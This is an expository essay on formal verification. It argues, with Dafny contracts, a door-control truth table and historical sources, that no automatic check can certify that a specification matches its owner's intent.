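# Why no automatic check can certify that a formal specification captures intent

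## What a proof of correctness establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what a written description, called a specification, requires. Programmers write the specification in a formal language, where every sentence has exactly one meaning, because a machine has to check the proof. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler, distributed systems and a cryptographic library among the software that researchers have verified. The labour of writing proofs long kept the method out of ordinary software. AI models now write code, specification and proof together, so many more people will encounter programs that come with proofs and will need to know what those proofs establish.

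The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the outputs. Testing establishes nothing certain about the inputs nobody tried. A proof covers every input because its steps hold for an arbitrary one, just as a student can use algebra to prove that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for every a and b without trying any numbers. Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean system, describes this in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) as the difference between confidence and a guarantee.

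### Contracts and verifiers

Verification mostly proceeds one function at a time. A function's specification is its contract, which has a precondition (what callers must supply) and a postcondition (what the result must satisfy). *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a page in the official guide to the verification tool Verus, works through a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by 8. Such integers run from −128 to 127, so an input of 100 would overflow. The precondition is therefore that the input lies between −16 and 15, and the postcondition is that the result equals eight times the input. With this contract, the function verifies. If other code calls it with 20, Verus reports an error at the call. The proof of the function assumes the precondition, and callers that meet it can rely on the postcondition.

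A verifier is a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification for every allowed input. Computer scientists write the statement to be proved as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that whenever an input satisfies the precondition P and the program C finishes running on it, the output satisfies the postcondition Q. Many verifiers translate the code and specification into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. When the solver can't find a proof, the programmer supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. A failed attempt can mean either that the code violates the specification or that the solver missed a proof that exists.

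Most of the research uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in contracts and a verifier that checks them. Verus provides both for Rust, a language for systems software. Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover. According to its reference manual, it has a minimal core program, called the kernel, that only checks proofs.

### Two questions, and an answer to one

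A successful proof establishes that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification is the right one. Dafny's introductory guide acknowledges this when it says that the proof shows the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

The guide also gives the example of a function Abs that should return the absolute value of an integer, with the postcondition that the result is at least 0. The obvious code, which flips the sign of negative numbers, verifies, but so does code that always returns 0. A program that calls Abs(3) cannot prove that the result is 3, even with the obvious code in place, because Dafny reasons about a call from the contract alone, and functions other than absolute value also satisfy that contract.

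In the extreme case, every program satisfies the contract. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that {P} C {Q} holds for any program C if no input can satisfy P or if every output satisfies Q. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately whether the verifier accepted a program and whether the specification captures the requirement.

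The standard for the second measurement is intent, which is what the program's owner (the person or group responsible for it) wants the program to do, before anyone formalizes it. Lahiri (2024) says in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that code can be checked against a specification mechanically, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches intent.

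### Removing duplicates from a list

Suppose an owner asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. The request can be read in two ways. On reading A, the program keeps one copy of each element, so [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. On reading B, it keeps only the elements that occur once, so the same list becomes [1,3,4].

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, found this ambiguity in HumanEval, a popular set of small Python problems, where the programmer meant reading B. When they had GPT-4 turn the description into postconditions, it produced one for each reading. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives code for reading A as a language model's typical response to the bare request. Lahiri's 2024 paper records a case in another problem set where the task called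 for B and GPT-4 wrote a Dafny contract for A. Adding detail to the description may not remove the ambiguity. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use a version that also asks the program to preserve the order of the remaining elements, and still give working code for both readings.

Here are three contracts for the function in Dafny's notation, with `s` for the input list and `r` for the result. The keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `==>` means "implies", `<==>` means "exactly when", and `multiset(s)[x]` is the number of times x occurs in s. The contracts have no precondition because the function accepts any list.

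```
W:  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in s
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]

A:  both clauses of W, and
    ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x in r

B:  both clauses of W, and
    ensures forall x :: x in r <==> multiset(s)[x] == 1
```

W requires that every element of the result occur in the input and that no element of the result repeat. A adds to W the requirement that every element of the input occur in the result. B instead adds to W the requirement that a value be in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input.

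Both [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4] satisfy W. The empty list does too, because it has no elements that could be missing from the input or repeated. This argument holds for every input, so it is a complete proof that a program that always returns the empty list is correct with respect to W, and a verifier will accept it. Contracts A and B both reject that program, because on [1,2,3,2,4] each requires a 1 in the result.

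On this input, W accepts 65 lists, namely every arrangement without repeats of some, all or none of the numbers 1 to 4. Contract A accepts 24 (the orderings of 1, 2, 3 and 4) and contract B accepts six (the orderings of 1, 3 and 4). Each clause of W is true of a correct program under either reading, so a reader who checks whether each clause is true will find no fault.

Published examples contain gaps like this, though they don't show how often models leave them. GPT-4's postcondition for reading B, which Endres and colleagues present as the one matching the programmer's intent, requires only that every returned element occur exactly once in the input, so the empty list passes. In his 2026 article, Lahiri adds a line requiring that every element that occurs once in the input appear in the result. This rules out the empty list, but [1,1,3,4] still passes because neither line forbids repeats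 in the result.

### Weak, too strong, adequate

Let S(x) be the set of outputs a specification accepts for an input x, and I(x) the set its owner would accept. The specification is weak if, for at least one x, it accepts an output the owner would reject (S(x) contains something outside I(x)). It is too strong if, for at least one x, it rejects an output the owner would accept (I(x) contains something outside S(x)). It is adequate if S(x) = I(x) for every x.

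These are relations between a text and an owner, so a contract's status can change even when its text does not. For owners who do not care about the order of the result, the three contracts are classified as follows.

| Contract | Accepts on [1,2,3,2,4] | Owner wants reading A | Owner wants reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 65 lists, among them [1,2,3,4], [1,3,4] and [] | weak | weak |
| A | the 24 orderings of 1, 2, 3, 4 | adequate | weak and too strong |
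| B | the 6 orderings of 1, 3, 4 | weak and too strong | adequate |

An owner who wants reading A with the original order preserved would find contract A too weak, since it accepts [4,3,2,1]. It is just as easy to make the contract too strong. Suppose the owner doesn't care about order, but someone adds a clause to contract A requiring the result to be in ascending order. A program that keeps the first copy of each element turns [3,1,3] into [3,1], which would satisfy the owner, but the program no longer passes verification.

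Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) write in *Verus-SpecGym* that a verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and that a correct program may fail to verify if the specification is too strong. The weak specification is harder to notice because the proof succeeds, whereas a failed proof prompts someone to investigate.

Contract A fails an owner who wants reading B in a different way from W. W leaves out a requirement, and adding one clause repairs it. Adding clauses to contract A cannot repair it for this owner, because it already rejects [1,3,4], the output the owner wants, and more clauses can only shrink the set of accepted outputs. Somebody has to notice the misreading and remove a condition. The proof can still succeed even though the contract is too strong. If the same misreading produced the code, the code matches the contract, the verifier accepts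 it, and the owner receives [1,2,3,4] with a valid proof.

Silva and colleagues define "strong" without reference to the owner. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Contracts A and B are both weak by that definition because they leave the order open. Requiring elements to stay in order of first appearance would make contract A strong, since the only output left for [1,2,3,2,4] would be [1,2,3,4]. But if the owner wanted B, this strong contract would capture the wrong reading. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can fix a unique behaviour that does not match the natural-language description. Their definition is still useful when the owner wants exactly one output for each input, because a contract that allows more than one must then accept at least one output the owner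 would reject.

The precondition can also weaken a contract. If contract A gains the precondition that the input contains no repeats, a program that returns its input unchanged will verify. The postcondition stays the same, but the contract now requires nothing for lists with repeats, which are the only inputs for which anyone needs the function. Verified callers would at least get an error if they passed a list with repeats, as with the call on 20 above, but callers outside the verified part of the program get no warning.

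### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects a valid implementation, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. A specification that is too weak is therefore incomplete, and one that is too strong is unsound. W is sound for both owners but complete for neither. Contract A is sound and complete for the owner who wants reading A, but neither sound nor complete for the owner who wants reading B.

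Some papers use the two words the other way round. Wang and colleagues call a contract sound if everything it accepts is also acceptable to a reference contract, and complete if it accepts everything the reference does. Agarwal and colleagues use the words in the same direction, with the informal problem statement in place of the reference. In this usage, W is complete but unsound. Both conventions are reasonable. This one borrows from the soundness of a proof system, which must not prove anything false. But a reader who compares "soundness" figures across papers may mistake one property for the other. Below, the words have Lahiri's sense unless a source's own usage requires otherwise.

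*SpecRL* (2026) uses "sound" and "complete" in the same direction as Lahiri, but measures the specification against the program instead of the owner's intent. A specification is sound if it accepts everything the program can do, and complete if it accepts nothing else. Dafny's proof establishes only soundness. Even a specification with both properties would only describe what the code does. For example, contract A plus the clause about order is both sound and complete for a program that keeps the first copy of each element, whether or not the program's owner wanted the 2 to disappear.

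## The argument, premise by premise

A verifier can compare a contract with a program because both are texts in a formal language. To certify that the contract is adequate, a machine would have to compare it with what the owner wants. The argument that no machine can do so has four steps:

1. An automatic check reads only recorded material, such as the request, the conversation around it, the code, the tests and the specification.
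2. Adequacy relates the specification to the owner's intent, which is not itself in that material.
3. Two people with different intents can leave the same record.
4. The check must then give both people the same verdict on the same specification. If the specification is adequate for one of them, it is inadequate for the other, so the verdict is wrong for one.

Suppose two owners each ask for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers, and each gets contract A, which requires one copy of every element. The first owner wanted that, but the second wanted only the elements that occur exactly once in the list. Their records are identical. A check that approves contract A is wrong for the second owner, and a check that rejects it is wrong for the first. A check could avoid both errors by declining to answer, but then it would not certify anything.

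The first premise applies to language models of any ability as well as to simple rules. For a language model, the recorded material includes its training data and any notes it keeps about the user. A check is "automatic" if it runs without asking the owner anything. If it does ask, the owner's answer becomes part of the record, and the argument applies to the longer record.

An example of the second premise comes from Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure remote computers. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, consider a user who asks for a program to "create a file at /some/path". The request leaves out the file's contents, its owner and its permissions. The user probably knows some of these details and takes others for granted, because they depend on the machine.

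The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Another request from the same paper is to copy a file from /path/a to /path/b. Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and manages others from there. The request could mean duplicating the file on the managed computer, sending it there from the controller, or fetching it back to the controller, so three administrators could type the same sentence and want different programs.

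The word "can" in this premise is better read as covering only intents that a real owner might plausibly have. If it also covered someone who types "remove duplicates" and wants the list reversed, the premise would be true of every record, but the conclusion would amount to little more than that anybody might mean anything. The requests about duplicates and copying satisfy the premise on the stricter reading, but others may not. Nearly everyone who asks for the cube of 5 wants 125. For a request like that, a machine's approval is about as good as a guarantee, though it still rests on an unproved assumption about what people mean by "cube".

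### The argument in symbols

Let E be the record. As before, an intent I gives, for each input x, the set I(x) of outputs the owner would accept. Let U(E) be the set of intents an owner could have and still leave exactly E behind. A check takes E and a specification S and returns a verdict. The check does not take I, so its verdict cannot vary with I while E and S stay the same.

An approval is therefore a guarantee only if it would be right whichever compatible intent the owner has:

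```
S is certifiable from E only if
    S(x) = I(x) for every input x and every I in U(E)
```

If S is adequate for two intents I₁ and I₂, then I₁(x) = S(x) = I₂(x) for every x, so I₁ and I₂ are the same intent. A specification is therefore certifiable only when U(E) has exactly one member.

An owner might ask only that the specification accept nothing unwanted, even if it rejects some acceptable programs. Then S(x) only has to lie inside every I(x), and a strict specification can sometimes serve several intents. Suppose one owner wants the original order preserved and another doesn't care about order. A specification that requires the original order works for both, although it is stricter than the second owner needs. No such compromise exists between readings A and B. On [1,2,3,2,4], reading A requires a 2 in the result and reading B forbids it, so no program can satisfy both owners.

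A machine can establish that a specification is inadequate if the specification fails for every intent in U(E), even without knowing which of those intents the owner has. Contract W, for example, accepts the empty list for [1,2,3,2,4], which both owners would reject. A machine that knows the two readings can report this fault with certainty and show the empty list as evidence. But it cannot conclude that a specification is what the owner wants just because it found no such fault.

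### The difference from undecidability

The limit on certification differs from similar-sounding, well-known limits in computer science. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The program and its input do settle whether the program stops, but no general method can work out the answer. An automatic check of a specification lacks a fact about the owner, though working out the answer from that fact may be trivial.

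A function that takes three true/false inputs and returns one true/false output has 2³ = 8 possible input combinations, so a table with eight rows describes it completely. Each row can hold either of two outputs, which makes 2⁸ = 256 such functions. A computer can list them all, compare any two and count those with a given property, so every question about them is decidable.

Suppose the function controls the front door of an office, and the record is a table in which the owner has filled in six of the eight rows.

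| Fire alarm sounding | Visitor has a badge | Office hours | Door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | ? |
| yes | no | no | ? |

Four functions agree with these six rows, and each would suit some owner. An owner who wants firefighters to get in at any hour would have the door open in both remaining rows. An owner who worries that thieves will set off the alarm to get in would keep it shut in both. An owner whose receptionist can let firefighters in during the day would have it open automatically only outside office hours, and an owner who has a guard only at night would have it open automatically only during office hours.

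Suppose a model writes a specification that keeps the door shut in both rows. It agrees with everything in the record, but so do the other three, and no computation on the six rows can identify the one the owner intended. A faster computer would not help, nor would an imaginary device that solved Turing's problem.

Even the question "is this the function the owner wants?" is decidable in the technical sense, which requires only that a correct program exist. For each possible owner, a trivial program answers yes to one of the 256 tables and no to the other 255. But the last two rows can be filled in four ways, each with its own program, and the record does not determine which of the four to run.

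Councilman and colleagues remark that the set of programs a user would accept may be undecidable, or may even be impossible for any program to list. That can happen, and it would add a second difficulty, but certification fails even in the door example, where the set is decidable.

### Earlier versions of the claim

Computer scientists have discussed the gap between specifications and intent since at least the 1970s, but some of the best-known writing on the limits of verification makes a different point.

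De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argue mainly about how people come to believe proofs. Mathematicians explain a proof to colleagues, rework it, generalize it and use it in other proofs, and this exposes errors. They think nobody will do this for the verification of a program, which runs to dozens of tedious pages, so verifications can never earn the same trust. This argument is about the proof, so it would apply even if everyone agreed that the specification was right.

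"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" discusses the gap between specification and intent in one short passage. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis found this self-evident and were surprised that it was controversial, but they would not object to verification on this ground. In their epigraph, the logician J. Barkley Rosser raises the same problem by asking how someone who offers a precise definition meant to match a vague intuition will show that the two are the same.

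Next, they say that proving a program matches its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. In practice, programmers change each in light of the other. This problem matters more now than it did then, because when one model writes both from a single reading of a request, the two are not independent even at the start.

Later that year the same journal, *Communications of the ACM*, printed a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) from someone with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software. The writer could not recall one case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful, and divided software errors into mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification. A proof that the program meets its specification addresses only the first kind. *Formal Methods*, which Berry calls more personal opinion than rigorous conclusion, places 65 to 85% of errors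 in the stages where people work out and write down requirements. Berry also passes on Oded Sudarsky's observation that formal methods preserve a misunderstanding of the real world in the specification, where clients may find it harder to spot because they have trouble reading formal definitions.

Edsger Dijkstra accepted the gap. His *A position paper on Software Reliability* distinguishes two questions that people conflate when they ask whether software is reliable. The first is whether the program meets its specification, which he calls correctness, and mathematics can settle it. The second is whether a tool that meets the specification is pleasant to use in its actual surroundings. He regards this question as outside science because it depends on an environment that nobody has formally defined. He declines to say which question matters more.

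In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), Dijkstra called a program "half a conjecture". He said the specification is the other half, and the programmer's task is to prove the whole conjecture. In a printed debate about the talk, which Denning (1989) introduces in *Teaching Computing Science*, Terry Winograd objected that this picture assumes somebody else has already done the hard work of producing a suitable formal specification. Dijkstra answered that the specification acts as a "logical firewall" between the "pleasantness problem", whether we want a system that meets the specification, and the "correctness problem", how to build one that does. He said each problem needs its own techniques, and named psychology and experimentation for the first.

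Pleasantness is close to adequacy, since Dijkstra defines it as the question of whether a machine that meets the specification is the one we would like to have. But he considered it outside mathematics because people and their surroundings are hard to formalize. The problem in the door example doesn't depend on that difficulty. Its inputs are exact and its environment is simple, yet four functions still fit the six rows.

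Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, comes closer to the modern claim by arguing that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. He proposed calling this "relative consistency" and dropping the word "correctness". His example is a program that must factor a number C into A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. When C is 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. If the programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14. In both cases the proof is valid, but the result is not what the programmer wanted.

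But Smith's main concern is the relation between a model and the world. In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Everyone knew what the system was for, but its designers had not thought of the moon. A specification based on their model would have left it out too, so a proof against that specification would not have revealed the problem. An owner whose intent is perfectly clear can still end up with a bad specification by being wrong about the facts. egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson, who writes on software safety, making both of Smith's points decades later. She says that verification shows only that two formal models are consistent, and that complete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist.

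In *Program verification* (1988), the most notorious paper in the dispute, Fetzer separates algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. He argues that deductive proof applies to algorithms but cannot guarantee how a program will perform. This limit is separate from the problem of capturing intent, because it would remain even if the specification matched the owner's intent perfectly. A letter that *Communications* printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification* complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee.

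*Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019), a later reply to Fetzer on a system-safety mailing list, answers the claim that program verification is impossible with a specification logically equivalent to TRUE. One step of logic proves that a real program meets it. Every program satisfies this specification, so the proof is valid but useless to almost any owner. The example happens to illustrate the gap between specification and intent, which Fetzer was not writing about.

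Le Charlier and Flener (1998) treat the informal step as part of the specification, which must make precise the link between a formal program and its informal purpose. They conclude that no specification can be written in a strictly formal language, and that arguments for a program's correctness have to be informal and should be as explicit as possible. This goes further than the four premises require. Contract B is strictly formal, and it is adequate for an owner who wants reading B and does not care about order. The premises imply only that nothing in contract B or the request shows whether a given owner fits that description.

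The claim is central to recent papers on AI-written code. In his 2024 paper, Lahiri explains it by saying that people express intent informally, in natural language, while a specification is formal. Informality makes U(E) larger, but it can't be the whole reason, because the table for the door is formal and still leaves four intents open. Lahiri gives a better reason in his 2026 article, and it is the second premise: the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

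Councilman and colleagues give the fullest statement of the argument. They represent a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept, and observe that nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to that set. The user knows the intent but, in their setting, cannot read the programming language. Their proposed system therefore has the user read and confirm a formal query, a specification in a language close to English, and then verifies the program against it. They insist that the user's involvement is "a property of the problem" and not a design choice.

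### Adding to the record

One objection is that an owner who has answered questions, supplied examples and corrected earlier drafts leaves much less room for misunderstanding than one who typed a single line. This is right because adding to the record can only rule intents out, so U(E) shrinks as E grows. Each row the owner adds to the door's table halves the number of functions left, and two more rows would leave one.

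Good questions make the process faster. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes in the 2026 article, has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a test on such an input shows the right result. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, one test uses the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] and shows the result [2,2]. A user who answers no rules out every candidate that keeps repeats. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

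But the information that shrank U(E) came from the users. TiCoder chose the questions, which a program can do well, but it could not answer them. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, though it does show that an owner's time is best spent answering well-chosen questions. For removing duplicates, a single question about [1,2,3,2,4] distinguishes reading A from reading B.

Answered examples can cover all eight of the door's rows, but a function on lists of integers has infinitely many possible inputs, and no finite number of examples covers them all. After answering the question about [1,2,3,2,4], the owner might still care about order or want special treatment for an empty list. Only a general rule covers every input. If the owner understands contract B and confirms that it is the rule, U(E) shrinks to one intent. But the owner has then read and approved a formal specification,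 which is the human step that the automatic check was meant to replace.

### Predicting what the owner meant

A second objection is that people are poor at checking specifications. A capable model trained on millions of requests may predict what an owner meant more reliably than a tired reviewer can interpret a page of formal logic.

There is evidence that machines catch faults that people miss. For the 2024 paper, Lahiri built a tool that tests Dafny specifications against examples of right and wrong outputs, and applied it to 64 specifications that other researchers had labelled by hand. At least three that they had labelled strong accepted wrong results. One was for a function that should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program that returned an absurdly high number would pass.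 Like the fault in contract W, these are faults on any sensible reading of the task, so finding them did not require knowing which reading was intended.

The tool also reported some specifications as wrong when the error was in the tests. In one case, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25. A mismatch between two parts of the record shows that something is wrong, but not which part. Smith had likewise said that a failed proof gives no more reason to trust the specification than the program.

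Choosing between readings is a different task, and there a limit applies to every predictor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine out of ten people who write "remove duplicates" want reading A. The best possible policy, given only that request, is to approve contract A every time, and it fails one owner in ten. In general, the highest accuracy anyone can reach from E alone is the share of the commonest intent among the people who would leave that record:

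```
best possible accuracy from E = the largest value of P(I | E) over all I in U(E)
```

A more capable model gets closer to this ceiling but can't pass it. The ceiling may be very high, presumably close to 100% for the cube of a number, and a sensible owner might then be happy to let the model decide. That would be a reasonable bet on strong evidence, but not certification, because the owners for whom the model is wrong leave the same record as everybody else and get the same confident approval.

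Agreement between models does not remove the problem either. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file, by which they meant duplicating it on the remote machine. All six models wrote code that sent the file there from the controller instead. The researchers suggest this may be because Ansible's copy module does that by default. Anyone who took the models' agreement as confirmation would have been misled. The six answers would be independent evidence only if they had different causes, and here they may all have had the same one.

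### Authority and accuracy

The last objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. People also work from records and make mistakes, so if a machine cannot certify a specification, perhaps nobody can.

The argument also applies to most human reviewers. An engineer whom the owner hires to review a contract has no access to the owner's wishes beyond the request and tests that a model would also read. If two intents would leave the same record, the engineer must give the same verdict for both, so the same limit on accuracy applies. An engineer who has worked with the owner for years may well judge better, but only because those years have added to the record.

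The owner's position is different because the door belongs to the owner, who therefore has authority over it. Authority is about whose wishes count, while accuracy is about whether a verdict on a specification is true to those wishes. Accuracy does not confer authority, so someone who could always guess how you were going to vote would still not be entitled to cast your vote. If a model predicts that the door should open for firefighters and the owner, having understood the question, says it should stay shut, then a specification that opens it is inadequate, however good the model's predictions have been so far.

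Like anyone else, the owner can misjudge whether a specification matches what they want. Someone who wants reading B may approve contract W because both its clauses are true. They know what they want but misjudge what the text allows. Experiments have found that people make such mistakes, and how often they do so is an empirical question.

Councilman and colleagues build their system around the same distinction, although they do not use these words. They first ask how to ensure that the formal specification matches the user's intent, and answer that the user must check it, which is a matter of authority. They then ask how to keep the user from wrongly believing that it matches, which is a matter of accuracy. On the Debian operating system, for instance, the package for the Python library numpy is called python3-numpy. A user who doesn't know this could approve a specification with the wrong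 package name. The formal query therefore contains the plain description "numpy", and a database supplies the correct name for each system.

On 21 programming tasks, the verifier proved correct code correct in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure how well it checks a program against the query. They don't measure how often a user would approve a wrong query.

So if certifying means guaranteeing, the owner cannot certify a specification either. Smith made a similar point about people and computers in general. People are not provably correct, and nobody expects them to be. We ask them to be reliable, experienced and capable of good judgment. But the owner and the machine fall short for different reasons. The machine lacks a fact about what the owner intended, so while the record stays the same, no improvement in the machine can bring its error rate below a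 certain level. The owner has that fact but may misread the specification. Clearer notation, well-chosen examples and more time can reduce that error, and machines can help with all three.

Owners can also delegate the decision. If an owner tells a model to choose the entries for the last two rows of the door's table, the model's choice is the one that counts. The owner may still be unhappy with that choice when the alarm sounds and the door stays shut.

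In large projects, it may not be clear whose intent the specification should capture. Smith imagines a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who must write a program that responds to the difference between two voltages. If a correct program is one that does what somebody intended, Smith asks, whose intent matters? The technician could judge the specification accurately and still lack the authority to say that it is what the people wanted.

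## What counts as intent, and when it can be stated exactly

The argument's second premise is that intent lies outside the recorded material. Whether this is true depends on what "intent" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

Suppose a shop keeps a list of customer numbers, one for each order, and wants to post a catalogue to everyone on it. The owner asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list. The words of the request fit both reading A (keep one copy of each number) and reading B (keep only the numbers that occur once). The owner had reading A in mind, since reading B would drop everyone who had ordered more than once. But the till enters 0 for customers who give no number, which the owner has never thought about. On reflection, the owner would want the program to leave out the 0, but reading A requires keeping it. The situation requires that each customer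 receive one catalogue. If some customers have registered twice and have two numbers, no program given only the list can ensure this.

Of these four, only the words are in the record, and they don't determine which reading was meant. An owner given reading B would not be satisfied to hear that it was a fair interpretation. Councilman and colleagues expect the formal version to accept some programs that the user would reject, even when the request is good and its formalization is the best possible.

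The record doesn't include what the owner had in mind, but the owner can report it. The owner may not yet have formed the view they would endorse on reflection, and that view could depend on how somebody asks the question. The owner has authority over the purpose, which is one catalogue for each customer rather than, say, each household, but no special authority over whether customers have registered twice. A machine with access to the shop's other databases might determine that more accurately.

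### What the surroundings need

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) locates requirements in the environment, his term for the part of the world where people will observe a program's effects. People who order a control system for a lift want the car to come when they press a button, and have no particular wishes about the program's internal states. Pamela Zave, who developed these ideas with Jackson, writes in her summary of their joint paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

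The program can affect the car only through switches and sensors. In Jackson's example, a sensor comes on when the car is between 8.25 inches below a floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can therefore tell the program to stop the motor as soon as the sensor comes on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, rises 8 inches and halts a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough for passengers to step out. Jackson gives the general pattern as an entailment:

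```
facts about the environment, specification ⊢ requirement
```

The symbol ⊢ means that the requirement follows logically from the facts and the specification on its left. If somebody has formalized all three, a machine can check that the requirement follows, and a verifier can check that the program meets the specification. Neither can check that the facts are true. If worn brakes let the car rise 10 inches, it stops 1.75 inches above the floor, even though the program still meets its specification.

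Somebody also has to say what the formal terms refer to. Jackson calls a rule that does this a designation. It has to be informal because it connects a symbol to something in the world. "x is the mother of y" doesn't settle whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. "x is the genetic mother of y" is better, though he notes that future genetic engineering could make even that unclear. He advises building on terms that people can apply reliably. "Flight" is hard to apply reliably because airlines cancel flights, split them between planes and combine them. People can recognize take-offs and landings fairly easily, so he defines a "trip" in terms of those.

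A bad designation can do harm. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was wired to the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it showed only whether the current was on. Jackson thinks the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made the mistake easy. Even a valid proof that the indicator always matched the current would not have helped the operators.

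### Disagreement and cases nobody considered

The premise also assumes there is an intent to find, and a group may not have one. Suppose three partners own the office from the door example. The door's table had two blank rows, both for a visitor without a badge while the fire alarm is sounding. The partners are considering three rules for those rows and rank them as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
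|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | open at any hour | stay shut | open only outside office hours |
| Partner 2 | stay shut | open only outside office hours | open at any hour |
| Partner 3 | open only outside office hours | open at any hour | stay shut |

Two of the three would rather have the door open at any hour than stay shut. Two would rather have it stay shut than open only outside office hours, and two would rather have it open only outside office hours than at any hour. Whichever rule the specification contains, a majority prefers one of the other two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

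In the earlier examples, the record was consistent with several intents, and the owner had one of them. Here, a machine could read all three partners' minds and still not find the group's intent. The partners may have a procedure for settling this, such as letting the senior partner decide. Until they use it, there is no set I(x) to compare with the specification, so the question of whether the specification is adequate has no answer.

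The same can happen with a single owner and an unexpected input. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars and motorcycles, but it is less clear whether it covers a military truck that the town wants to mount there as a memorial. If the council never considered memorials, there is little point in asking what it meant. Somebody has to decide, and in law the decision becomes a precedent that adds content to the rule.

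Galois, which verifies software for clients, describes the same experience in its essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. When asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, clients tend to answer that they don't know because they haven't thought about that situation. When told that allowing it would also permit something else, they don't know whether that should be allowed either.

To allow for this, the definition of adequacy needs a third category. For a given input, the owner would accept some outputs, reject others, and have no view on the rest. A specification fits the owner's decisions so far if it accepts all the acceptable outputs and none of the unacceptable ones. Usually many specifications do. If someone then asks the owner about an undecided output, the answer is a new decision. If a model fills in the case without the owner being consulted, the specification contains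 a choice the owner didn't make. The contract's writer can instead use the precondition to exclude inputs with undecided outputs, but the program will still do something if it receives such an input.

### Why examples do not fix a rule

Finitely many examples, as with removing duplicates, leave the general rule open. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical worry in a passage that *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be made to fit the rule. Saul Kripke turned this into an arithmetical puzzle in a 1982 book. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, give his invented operation "quus" as follows:

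```
x quus y  =  x + y    if x and y are both less than 57
          =  5        otherwise
```

Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's earlier sums all fit both addition and quus.

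For any finite list of examples, infinitely many functions agree with all of them and differ elsewhere. A test suite that adds only numbers below 57 will pass a program that computes quus. Programmers routinely deal with a similar operation. When a typical processor adds two signed 8-bit integers, it gives the ordinary sum up to 127 and then wraps round to the negative numbers, so 100 + 100 comes out as −56.

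The sceptic's other claim is about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that if we reply that the person had learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can answer that this rule is also open to a deviant interpretation. Replying that the person was always disposed to answer 125 works no better. People have dispositions only for numbers small enough to handle, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition for larger numbers. A disposition also shows what somebody would say, not what they ought to say.

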